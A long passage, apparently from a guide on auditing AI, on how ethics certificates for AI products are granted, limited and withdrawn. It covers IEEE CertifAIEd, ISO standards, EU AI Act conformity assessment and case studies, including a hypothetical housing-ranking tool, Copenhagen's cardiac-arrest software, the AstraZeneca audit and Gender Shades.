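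Fewer levels are not a complete answer. With only three, a product close to a boundary would still change its grade because of a small difference, and the change would look larger. It is more helpful to show the uncertainty and the worst result next to the letter. For the housing tool, the office could publish a table like this:

| Value | Grade | Likely range | Worst criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
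| Transparency | C | C | Documentation of the data (D) |
| Fairness, including the office's own criterion | B | A to B | Urgent households' chance of reaching a caseworker (E, but the evidence allows A to E) |

A buyer in a hurry can still read just the second column, but one who reads the whole row learns that the B for fairness hides the tool's most serious problem and that more home visits could show how large that problem is. The office should also state its scoring and rounding rules, because other offices can compare their grades with its own only if they calculate them the same way.

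## Granting, limiting and withdrawing a certificate

If the maker of the housing tool applies for a certificate, the certification body can grant it, grant it with limits or refuse it, and may later have to withdraw a certificate it has granted. The findings behind the decision can include many ranges and doubts, as they do for the housing tool, but a buyer who looks the tool up will find that it either has a certificate or doesn't.

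### IEEE CertifAIEd from enquiry to mark

The IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, runs a certification programme for the ethics of AI products called CertifAIEd. IEEE Standards Association's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Process* describes four phases:

1. In the enquiry phase, the maker explains to IEEE-authorised assessors what the product does and whom it affects. They agree on what the certificate will cover.
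2. In the profiling phase, they go through 26 values, including dignity, trust and fairness. For each one they think of concrete situations in which the product could undermine or support it. The result, a profile of ethical risks and rewards, determines which criteria apply.
3. In the assessment phase, the maker collects evidence for each criterion, with feedback from the assessors. It compiles the evidence into a Case for Ethics, which argues that the product and its use are ethically sound.
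4. In the certification phase, an authorised certifier independently reviews the Case and reports on every criterion. If the certifier is satisfied, the product gets a certificate, a mark and an entry in a public registry.

The separate certifier is an important safeguard because assessors who have spent months helping a maker improve its evidence may find it hard to refuse a certificate.

The criteria come in four suites: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. For the accountability suite, a group of volunteers held 16 workshops to work out what makes an organisation more or less accountable for its AI. IEEE calls the helpful factors "drivers" and the harmful ones "inhibitors":

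| Factor | Type | A question it could raise about the housing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational governance and maturity | Driver | Who at the maker answers for a wrong ranking? |
| Clarity of operations | Driver | Has the maker specified what the tool does with a half-empty form? |
| Human oversight | Driver | Do caseworkers understand a rank well enough to overrule it? |
| User interactions | Driver | Do people know that software ranks applications, and can they challenge a rank? |
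| Upholding an ethical profile | Driver | Does anyone keep a register of ethical problems? |
| Random and systematic errors | Inhibitor | What does the maker do if errors cluster in one group? |
| Rubber stamping | Inhibitor | Did the maker write its fairness policy only to get the certificate? |
| Inadequate records | Inhibitor | Can anyone reconstruct last March's ranking? |

Including inhibitors is sensible because a maker can have every recommended policy and follow none of them. However, most of the evidence IEEE lists for the drivers consists of documents, such as organisation charts, design specifications and management sign-offs. An assessor who suspects rubber stamping will learn more from the interviews with employees and clients that IEEE lists under the ethical profile.

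Each requirement is either mandatory or recommended and applies to particular "duty holders", such as the system's developer, operator or maintainer. In the housing case, the maker is the developer and the housing office is the operator, so the maker may need the office's cooperation to get its certificate.

The requirement on user interactions is that the *user* must have ways to opt out and to challenge a decision, but the housing tool's users are caseworkers. IEEE's list of stakeholders includes end users but not people who are affected by a system without using it. An assessor who applied the requirement literally could give the tool a good score even if no applicant could challenge a rank.

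The profile also places the product at one of three impact levels. A low-impact product has to meet the fewest requirements, a medium-impact product more, and a high-impact product all of them. The high level covers any product that presents a likelihood of harm to well-being, health, safety, security, privacy or welfare. The housing tool clearly belongs there. Taken literally, the definition would also cover almost anything that handles personal data, so assessors must be judging how likely and how serious the harm has to be.

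### The Vienna email sorter

The programme's first real test was a low-impact product. An energy company in Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility group owned by the City of Vienna, receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Someone used to spend the whole working day skimming them and sorting them into about 15 categories. The group trained software to do this, using several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. Staff still read every email and decide how to answer it, so the likely result of a wrong category is a delay.

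According to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*, five IEEE experts then heard how the system worked and rated how likely it was to undermine each of the 26 values. They judged the overall risk to be low and chose accountability as the most relevant suite. Wiener Stadtwerke then had to provide evidence on 43 criteria, some technical, such as error analysis, and some organisational, such as avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". Its Case for Ethics ran to 150 pages. According to Digital Austria's *AI Policy Forum* (2022), the evidence included screenshots, role definitions, minutes of meetings and results of data analysis.

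The experts reported how far the system met each criterion and what the company could improve. They also confirmed that the Case justified certification. IEEE Standards Association's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) announced the mark in November.

For a program that sorts emails, 43 criteria and 150 pages is a lot of work, and these were only part of one suite at the lowest level. The housing tool would need every requirement in at least the accountability and bias suites. In a later case, the software company Digicust reports that its certification by the German testing company TÜV SÜD took about a year and ended in summer 2024.

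The Vienna case shows that a willing organisation can complete the process. It is weaker evidence that the process would stop a bad product, since the system posed little risk and both sides wanted the pilot to succeed. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke whose expertise had helped to start the project, wrote the published account. He considers the scrutiny sufficient to protect the people affected, but outsiders cannot easily check this. In a comment below the account, someone who was considering the programme asked to see the full report, the 26 values and the 43 criteria. IEEE has published the upper tier of the accountability criteria, but not the more detailed lower tier.

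### From five scores to one mark

IEEE's assessors apply two tests to the evidence for each requirement. They check that there are no critical findings in the detailed mandatory requirements, and they give an overall score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Excels baseline requirements |
| 4 | Sustains baseline requirements |
| 3 | Meets baseline requirements (usual pass mark) |
| 2 | Needs improvement |
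| 1 | Does not meet requirements |

Assessors can require more than a 3 where an element carries a particularly strong risk. The overall score combines several sub-goals, so good results can offset weak ones within a requirement. However, the check for critical findings should catch the worst cases.

The mark does not show these scores. A product that just reaches a 3 on every requirement gets the same mark as one that earns a 5 on all of them. A buyer also cannot tell from the word "certified" that assessors examined a product only for accountability and at the lowest level, as they did in Vienna. The report to the maker contains all of this, so a housing office should ask for it and treat a refusal as a warning sign.

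IEEE's accountability specification states in capital letters that it is not an IEEE standard, and it has not gone through the consensus procedure that IEEE uses for its standards. The IEEE name on a certificate can also mislead buyers into assuming that the product complies with an IEEE standard.

### The cheaper "assessed" mark

In 2026 IEEE introduced a second mark, "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* describes it as a bridge between a product that nobody has audited and one with full certification. An individual who has passed two IEEE courses buys a licence, carries out a basic review with the CertifAIEd criteria and submits it to a registry on the company's behalf. The fees are:

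| Fee | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's licence | New lead assessors | $999 a year |
| Registry entry | The company with the product | $499 a year |
| Upgrade to full certification | The company with the product | $2,999 once, minus the registry fee |

Presumably the company also pays the assessor. IEEE states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for product certification, and its description of the programme mentions neither a passing score nor a separate certifier. The mark therefore shows that a trained person has assessed the product, but not that they judged it favourably. IEEE lists among the mark's benefits that it "proves company dedication to ethical AI", but a basic review cannot prove that.

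A small company may still benefit from the assessment. For a few hundred dollars plus the assessor's time, it can find its worst problems before it pays for certification. But the two marks have nearly the same name, and a buyer who sees the CertifAIEd logo in a brochure could easily miss the word "assessed".

### Certificates for organisations and for products

CertifAIEd certifies products, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system. The organisation chooses which of the standard's controls apply to it and justifies its choices in a "statement of applicability". A housing office that relies on such a certificate should read that statement and check that the certificate covers the department that makes the housing tool.

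ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which requires a two-stage first audit, surveillance audits at least once a year and a full renewal every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to use auditors who understand AI systems and their risks, and to allow enough audit time for the organisation's size and the complexity of its AI work. Without such rules, a certifier could send auditors who normally review office procedures to an AI company for two days and issue a certificate that looks the same as one based on a suitable audit.

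Certifiers of products, processes and services follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The person who decides on the certificate must not have taken part in the evaluation, and the certifier may not act as a consultant on the product it certifies. The certifier also needs procedures for changes to the product, for complaints and for suspending or withdrawing certificates. The standard leaves the criteria for a good product to the scheme, the set of requirements and rules under which the certifier works, so two certifiers can both follow ISO/IEC 17065 and apply very different tests to the same software. A standard on how to design such schemes for AI, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), is still a draft and was open to public comment until 3 November 2026.

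Some companies have both kinds of certificate. BSI, the British standards body and certifier, examined facial recognition software from Corsight. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports that the review included tests on controlled data sets and poor-quality data, as well as checks for bias. Corsight already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a police force that wants to know how often the software confuses two faces would need the results of the product review.

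Accreditation also covers only specific work. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* reports that the British and Dutch accreditation bodies have accredited BSI to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. That accreditation does not cover BSI's product tests, so a buyer would have to check separately whether those are accredited.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

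Before a maker sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, it has to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, for example on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. This procedure is called conformity assessment. It can involve a "notified body", an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task, but often it doesn't. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments lead to this division:

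| System | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
| Biometric system, if such standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Other uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and essential public services | The maker |
| AI in products under the EU laws listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

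Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU recognises for showing compliance with a law. The Commission can also issue "common specifications" to fill gaps in these standards. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the national regulator replaces the notified body.

If Annex III covers the housing tool at all, its maker would assess it without an outside body. The CE marking would rest on the maker's own declaration, even though the tool affects who gets a home. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. For now, an office that wants an independent opinion has to ask for a voluntary certificate in its tender or commission an audit. The fundamental rights impact assessment would not provide one, because the office carries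 it out itself.

#### Dates and standards in late 2026

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies that the 2026 amendments are not a general pause. The amendments delay the obligations for Annex III systems until December 2027. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 August 2028 as the corresponding date for AI in Annex I products.

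The European Union's amending regulation also changes how these products are certified. Assessors must now examine the manufacturer's quality management system as well as the product. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI inside them under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a sector's rules let a manufacturer skip outside assessment, it may still do so if it applies standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. If a product falls under both annexes, the manufacturer follows the sector's procedure.

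EN 18286 is the first standard in support of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires makers of high-risk AI to have such a system.

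A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might think it has already covered this. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the EU's AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the Act in 2024, so it is not among the harmonised standards. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares what Article 17 demands with what ISO/IEC 42001 offers:

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
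|---|---|
| Design checks and tests for each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls the organisation can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the organisation can select |
| Monitoring of the product after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

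EN 18286 closes these gaps, but it also covers the organisation, and the Act's requirements for the system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight, need other standards. Makers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards to those requirements, so they need a notified body as long as EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard. As more standards are introduced, the law will require fewer outside checks of biometric AI.

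Certifiers are preparing by getting accredited. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* describes the German testing firm as the first laboratory accredited for biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch body that accredited DEKRA also gave BSI a temporary accreditation in March (BSI, 2026). Accreditation helps a company become a notified body, but a member state still has to designate the company.

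### New schemes from BSI and the media industry

Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that BSI had launched three schemes. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes them briefly:

- The biometric scheme is a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act for high-risk systems.
- The scheme for large language models tests a model that a company has adapted to its own purposes, against measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose.
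- The risk management scheme examines how a maker identifies and controls the risks of an AI product.

Only the second focuses on how well a model performs. The third examines a procedure, so a product with high remaining risks could pass if its maker had identified and managed them in the recognised way. BSI lists all three under "assessment", but lists ISO/IEC 42001 and its own general test of AI performance under "get certified". Buyers should therefore ask a supplier that mentions one of the three whether it has a certificate or only a report.

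Some industries have their own schemes. The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), a non-profit organisation that audits media companies, certifies how publishers use AI. Its *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide* sets out eight areas, including disclosure, human oversight, bias and staff training. A publisher completes a checklist and submits documents. AAM then lists the gaps, advises on how to close them and gives the publisher time to do so. It reviews certified companies every year.

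This scheme can be much more specific than a general one. For example, a publisher must label images that AI generated from a prompt, even if someone later edited them. Text needs a label only if AI generated all of it and humans hardly refined or supervised it. A certified magazine therefore need not tell readers that AI drafted an article if an editor reworked it. This rule may be reasonable, but readers who see an ethical AI seal might expect a stricter one. The section on bias applies only to publishers that train or modify models, so it doesn't cover those that use an unmodified chatbot.

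In September 2026 the trade magazine Editor & Publisher became the first to earn the certificate, according to the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM)'s *Editor & Publisher Becomes First Publisher to Achieve AAM Ethical AI Certification* (2026). The magazine's editor-in-chief found it valuable to compare written policies with what the staff did. In October, ABC UK announced a partnership with AAM on AI certification in *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*.

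AAM's advice on closing gaps helps publishers, but it is close to consultancy. BSI states that it will not provide both consultancy and certification to the same client where this could create a conflict of interest. Certification is also a benefit of AAM's publisher membership, so AAM checks organisations that pay it dues. AAM is accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, but for a separate scheme on trustworthy journalism (ANSI, 2022). It mentions no accreditation for AI in its guide to ethical AI certification.

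### Conditions and limits on scope

A certifier with doubts about a product can require improvements before granting the certificate, as AAM does, or grant it with a deadline for making them. A deadline is reasonable if the problem cannot seriously hurt anyone in the meantime, such as a missing report on energy use. It is a bad way to deal with harm that assessors have already measured, because buyers will rely on the certificate while the harm continues.

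The certifier has found that the share of urgent households the housing tool misses is 14 percentage points higher in the smaller language group. The housing office plans to have caseworkers read every application from that group, but nobody has tested whether this works. The certifier should refuse the certificate for now. The housing office might still be justified in using the tool for a year, since it knows about the problem and can watch the results. But offices that know nothing about the problem would also see the certificate, and they might skip the extra reading.

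The refusal should state what would change the decision. The tenants' association has proposed a three-month trial to show that the extra reading brings the error rate in the smaller group down to 6%. About 200 applications from that group arrive in three months. If 12 of them were ranked too low, the rate would be 6%, but with a margin of error of about 3 points, so it might still be as high as the present 9%. After a year and 800 applications, the margin would be about 1.6 points, and the certifier could rule out 9%. The trial should therefore last a year, but the office should stop it early if the results are clearly bad.

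If the trial succeeds, the certifier can limit the certificate to offices where caseworkers do the extra reading. The maker cannot force caseworkers to do it, so the certifier should require the maker to put the limit in its contracts, and should visit a few offices to check that they comply. Limiting the certificate to applicants who speak the main language at home would be simpler but less useful, because most offices would buy the tool for all their applicants, and the maker would advertise it as certified and mention the 800 people excluded only in a footnote.

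### Expiry, surveillance and withdrawal

A certificate becomes less reliable with time even if the product stays the same. IEEE acknowledges that its certification gradually loses its effect as technology, law and public expectations change. *Article 44* of the EU AI Act limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in Annex I products. The notified body can renew it after a new assessment.

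If the maker of the housing tool retrained its model every year, the last model under a four-year certificate could be three versions later than the one assessors tested. Checks between the first assessment and the expiry date, known as surveillance, therefore matter more than the date itself.

For the housing tool, the certifier could have caseworkers recheck the 200 or so applications that arrive from the smaller group each quarter, and react if 18 or more (9%) have too low a rank. Chance plays a large part in such small numbers:

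| True error rate | Chance that one quarterly check finds 18 or more errors | Chance that at least one of four does |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, as promised | 6% | 21% |
| 9%, as before the extra reading | 54% | 95% |

A single check would miss the return of the old problem almost half the time. But if the certifier withdrew the certificate after any bad quarter, a tool that worked as promised would have about a one in five chance of losing it within a year. It would be better for the certifier to investigate after a bad quarter, with more files and some home visits, and then decide whether to withdraw the certificate.

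When a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it can set the maker a deadline to correct the problem. If the maker doesn't, the notified body has to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the problem. It must give reasons, and the maker can appeal. These steps protect makers from arbitrary decisions, but a system that ranks applicants, for example, can keep ranking them wrongly until the deadline. When the harm is serious, the notified body should suspend the certificate first and lift the suspension once the maker has fixed the problem.

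Software can keep running after its certificate is withdrawn, so the housing office's contract should require the maker to report any suspension within days and allow the office to stop using the tool without a penalty. The office also needs another way to rank applications, or it will have to keep using the tool whatever the certifier decides.

Other buyers need to hear about the withdrawal too. AAM names only the companies that pass, which spares publishers embarrassment and probably encourages them to apply. But if a publisher disappears from the list, outsiders can't tell whether it failed its review or chose to leave. Entries for IEEE's "assessed" mark depend on an annual fee, so a product may be missing only because the fee wasn't paid. A registry that kept old entries, with the date and reason for any change, would be more useful.

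### When the underlying model changes

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after release, changes to the system and its performance are exempt if the maker planned and documented them at the first assessment. Writing only that it "will retrain the model regularly" does little to help a maker qualify, because it doesn't specify how the performance may change.

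The same idea would work for a voluntary certificate. The maker and the certifier could agree in advance which changes the certificate allows:

| Change to the housing tool | What should happen to the certificate |
|---|---|
| The maker corrects a spelling mistake on the caseworkers' screen | It stays valid, and the maker records the change |
| The maker retrains the model on new applications with the same questions | It stays valid if the maker repeats the agreed tests and neither language group does worse |
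| The retrained model fails one of those tests | It covers only the old version, which offices keep using |
| The maker switches to a different kind of model or adds new questions to the form | The new version needs a new assessment before release |
| An office uses the ranking to choose which tenants to inspect | It does not apply, because nobody assessed this use |

The agreed tests for retraining should cover more than overall accuracy. The maker could run the old and new versions on last year's 4,000 applications and list every household that moves into or out of the top 1,000. If far more households from one language group drop out than move in, the certifier should find out why before the new version goes to any office.

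A product built on another company's language model can change without its maker doing anything, because the supplier may update the model or retire it. The maker should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and the certificate should name it. Otherwise "version 3" of a product could behave differently in June than it did in May. EU law requires makers of high-risk systems and the suppliers of their components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. A maker can use that agreement to demand notice of updates and enough time to test them. If the supplier refuses, the certifier should shorten the certificate's validity or not grant it at all.

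### What to read on a certificate

Most of a certificate's value lies in details that don't appear in a logo. If the housing tool passes its trial, an office that is thinking of buying it should look for the following:

| What to look for | What it could be for the housing tool | Reason to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it | An outside body with accreditation for this scheme | The accreditation is for a different scheme |
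| What it covers | Version 3 of the tool, with the version of its model | It covers the maker's management system |
| Which use | Ranking applications for social housing, where caseworkers read every application from the smaller language group | The office has no staff for the extra reading |
| Which requirements | The accountability and bias criteria, at the highest impact level | Assessors looked only at accountability, or at a lower level |
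| Conditions | Quarterly checks of about 200 files | A deadline for improvements has already passed |
| Dates | Issue, expiry and latest surveillance check | Nobody has checked the tool since the certificate was issued |
| Current status | Valid, according to the certifier's registry | The only proof is a PDF from the seller |
| The report behind it | Available to buyers, with the score on every criterion | The maker shares only the mark |
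| Where to complain | A contact at the certifier, open to applicants as well as offices | Only the maker can contact the certifier |

An office can check most of these in an hour. If it has time for only one, it should compare the certified use with how its caseworkers will use the product, because the other checks are irrelevant if the two differ.

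## Writing recommendations and checking that they are carried out

The maker of the housing tool learns from the certifier's refusal that the tool misses too many urgent households in the smaller language group, but not what to change. A usable recommendation includes the fault, its cause, the change needed, who will make it, the deadline, and the test the tool must pass before the recommendation is closed. A recommendation to "improve fairness for applicants who speak other languages" wouldn't help much, because the maker could claim to have followed it after almost any change.

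Assessors are most likely to neglect the cause of a fault. Their check of 400 files showed that the tool ranked 9% of the smaller group too low and 4% of the larger one, but not why. Suppose they reread the 18 wrongly ranked files from the smaller group. In most of them, the applicant wrote something like "water in wall" under comments but left the box for damp unticked. A caseworker understands the comment, but the model classes the flat as dry because the box is unticked. Home visits reveal a separate problem: some applicants leave out urgent facts altogether. Retraining the model can fix the first problem but not the second.

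The assessors could therefore make three recommendations:

| | Read the files | Retrain the model | Translate the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Urgent households in the smaller group get no attention | The tool ranks 9% of the smaller group too low | Some forms lack urgent facts |
| Cause | Caseworkers rarely look below rank 1,000 | The model ignores comments and trusts unticked boxes | The form exists in one language |
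| Change | Read every application from this group, whatever its rank | Use the comments, and flag contradictory answers | Offer the same questions in applicants' main languages |
| Who | Head of the housing office | The maker's head of development | The office's applications manager |
| Deadline | Next Monday | Six months | Three months |
| Test that closes it | The other two recommendations have passed their tests | On files the maker has never seen, the tool ranks at most 6% of the smaller group and 4% of the larger one too low | In 100 home visits with an interpreter, at most 5 forms lack a fact that would have raised the rank |

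The extra reading protects applicants during the repairs. The test for the form is fairly strict. The form would pass only about 6% of the time if the true rate of forms still lacking an urgent fact were 10%, and about 98% of the time if it were 2%.

Some findings need to be explained publicly rather than fixed. If an owner has to choose between two incompatible values, assessors should check whether it has published an explanation that affected people can find and understand.

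### Ranking recommendations and deciding when to stop

Assessors should rank recommendations by how grave, widespread, reversible and likely the harm is. The cost of a repair can affect its deadline but should not affect its rank, or cheap improvements will crowd out important ones. A maker with 20 recommendations could carry out the 18 easiest and report that it had completed 90%. Four classes are probably enough:

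| Class | When it applies | Example from the housing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or do not start | The harm is grave and hard to undo, and no interim measure prevents it | Nobody has time to read the smaller group's files |
| Protect people now, then repair | The harm is grave, but an interim measure can prevent most of it | The 9% error rate, if caseworkers do the extra reading |
| Repair by the next version | The harm is moderate or easy to undo | Caseworkers need several clicks to correct a rank |
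| Improve when convenient | Nobody is likely to suffer soon | The maker publishes no energy report |

Stopping can cause harm too, since the old procedure made more errors in the larger group. The housing office should therefore try the extra reading first, but decide in advance on a condition for stopping, for example that caseworkers have read fewer than 95% of the smaller group's files after three months. Without such a condition, an interim measure that fails can go on for years.

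The case for waiting is stronger before release, because nobody depends on the product yet. At that stage, "Do not deploy" can be the right recommendation even for a harmless product if nobody has shown that it does any good.

### The cardiac arrest tool in Copenhagen

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), a Z-Inspection assessment based on expert workshops, shows how hard it can be to recommend the right remedy. It reports that dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service had failed to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, delaying resuscitation. The service therefore worked with a start-up whose software monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. Region Hovedstaden, the regional authority, identifies the start-up as Corti. The service began using the software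 in autumn 2020.

A randomised trial had already tested the software. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 confirmed arrests when they saw the alerts and 90.5% of 336 when they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 6.8 percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

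On its own, the software recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, but about 82% of its alerts were false. If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

Zicari and colleagues identified ten ethical issues. For example, the training data probably did not represent different accents well enough, and nobody had involved the dispatchers in the design. They also found it unclear whether dispatchers should defer to the software. They made five preliminary recommendations, but none has a deadline or a test for completion. The right-hand column suggests tests that could have closed them:

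| What Zicari and colleagues recommended | A test that could close it |
|---|---|
| Help dispatchers understand alerts, for instance by showing which words triggered them | A new trial in which dispatchers recognise more arrests with explanations than without |
| Train on more representative data, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on the software | Results by callers' language and by patients' age and sex |
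| Involve potential patients and callers | A list of their requests, with the service's answers |
| Study how dispatchers' questions affect the software's accuracy | A published result |
| Ask the authorities whether the software needs certification as a medical device | A written answer |

The team planned to rank the issues by urgency and verify claims before its final report. But the team could not force the service to act, and Vetter and colleagues say that getting owners to act is an open problem. DataEthics.eu's *How to use the EU's Trustworthy AI guidelines in practice* stresses that the assessment neither approved the system nor declared it unethical.

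The following year, members of the team returned to the first recommendation. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) compares a future in which the software explains its alerts with one in which it doesn't. Explanations can help people find errors, but they can also mislead, and some experiments suggest that users of an easily understood model notice fewer of its mistakes. Amann and colleagues concluded that the value of explanations depends on the setting, the users and how well developers have validated the system. The paper does not report progress on all five recommendations.

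They also suggest that the many false alarms may explain why dispatchers distrusted the software. If so, reducing false alarms might help more than explaining them. Assessors who don't know the cause should recommend an experiment to find it before recommending a remedy.

Zicari and colleagues asked how much improvement justifies using the system but did not set a threshold. Stopping its use immediately would have been hard to justify, since missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. A better recommendation might have been to continue using it for a limited time, change one thing and repeat the trial.

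The region has since adopted another tool from Corti. Healthcare Denmark's *Emergency Medical Services in Denmark* reports that a model for stroke calls detected 63% of cases, compared with 52.7% for dispatchers. The same kind of comparison looked promising for cardiac arrest, so a buyer should also ask how many strokes dispatchers recognise when they use the tool.

### Checking the retrained housing tool

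Suppose the maker of the housing tool retrains its model and reports these results:

| Applicants wrongly ranked too low in a year | Main language at home (3,200) | Another language at home (800) | All (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 192 (6%) | 48 (6%) | 240 |
| Tool before retraining | 128 (4%) | 72 (9%) | 200 |
| Tool after retraining | 128 (4%) | 40 (5%) | 168 |

Both groups now do better than before the office had the tool. There are also fewer errors than the 176 expected if caseworkers ranked the smaller group by themselves, as the tenants' association prefers. On these figures, the association's strongest argument for two separate lists no longer holds.

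However, the office still has to check several things before it closes the recommendation:

- **How many files are behind the 5%?** If caseworkers checked 200 and found 10 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%, so the true rate could still be above the old 6%.
- **Had the model seen these files?** A model can do well on applications from its own training data and badly on next year's.
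- **Whose ranks did the maker count?** If caseworkers had already corrected some of them during the extra reading, the improvement may be partly theirs.
- **Are there new errors?** A fall from 72 to 40 could mean that the maker fixed 32 cases, or that it fixed 60 and created 28 others.
- **Does every language group benefit?** If 100 of the 800 applicants speak the same language and 15 of them rank too low, their error rate is 15%, even though the average is 5%.
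- **Who lost a place?** If 32 more urgent households from the smaller group now reach the top 1,000, 32 other households must have dropped out. The office should make sure that their need was not urgent.

Even if all the answers are good, the 5% doesn't include errors caused by facts missing from the form. The maker may also have trained the model to agree with caseworkers, in which case both could make the same mistake. Caseworkers should therefore continue the extra reading until the translated form has passed its own test. They should also ask about missing facts, which the extra reading can't supply.

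The office should record separately whether the maker reports a recommendation as done and whether someone else has confirmed it. It should also let the maker reject a recommendation if the maker gives a written reason. A new model needs new checks even after a recommendation is closed. Z-Inspection's developers call such continued monitoring "ethical maintenance". An overall grade is a poor substitute for these checks because it may stay the same after an important repair.

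### The AstraZeneca audit

Large companies face the further difficulty that a recommendation may have to reach hundreds of teams. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit. They attended meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

AstraZeneca published ethics principles for data and AI in November 2020. A year later, an outside professional services firm examined how well the company applied them. The auditors used interviews and documents to review the company's overall governance and study selected AI projects in depth, but they did not test any models. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. Its results were for decision-makers inside the company.

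Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large organisation:

- **Scope.** One manager insisted that his team did "large scale analytics", not AI. The company settled such disputes with examples. A routine statistical test during data analysis was outside the rules, but an automated test that assigns patients to groups in a clinical trial was covered. Because the company had no full inventory of its AI systems, the auditors relied on the business to choose projects for review.
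- **Communication.** Writing the principles took more than six months and introducing them took another year. Some parts of the company still didn't know about the compliance document when the auditors arrived.
- **Suppliers.** Asked about one system's training data, an employee replied, "I don't know to be honest", because an outside partner held the data. If a company applies stricter rules to its own systems than to those it buys, teams may simply outsource risky projects.
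- **Attention.** The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams. But some staff worried that preparing for the audit was taking over from the work it was meant to encourage.

It helps to build recommendations into existing routines. AstraZeneca, for example, could add ethical criteria to its purchasing process instead of creating a new committee for suppliers. Staff are more likely to ignore a rule that duplicates an existing one or has no clear connection to their daily work.

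The study shows that such an audit is feasible and can prompt activity inside a company. Mökander and Floridi did not measure the audit's effects on AstraZeneca's AI systems, so the study doesn't show that the systems became safer or fairer. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research through a studentship that the university administered. The two researchers disclose this and describe how they tried to protect their independence.

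### When companies repaired their face-analysis software

An earlier case comes closer to measuring whether an audit leads to repairs. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second test with the same set of photographs, which also included two companies that the first study had not covered:

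| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018, after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first study had released new versions and greatly reduced their errors. Public pressure probably contributed, because the study named competing companies and gave each a number that outsiders could recheck. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell whether they had improved too. The first three companies also knew which test they had failed and could have prepared for it. Better accuracy also doesn't settle whether anyone should use software to guess people's gender.

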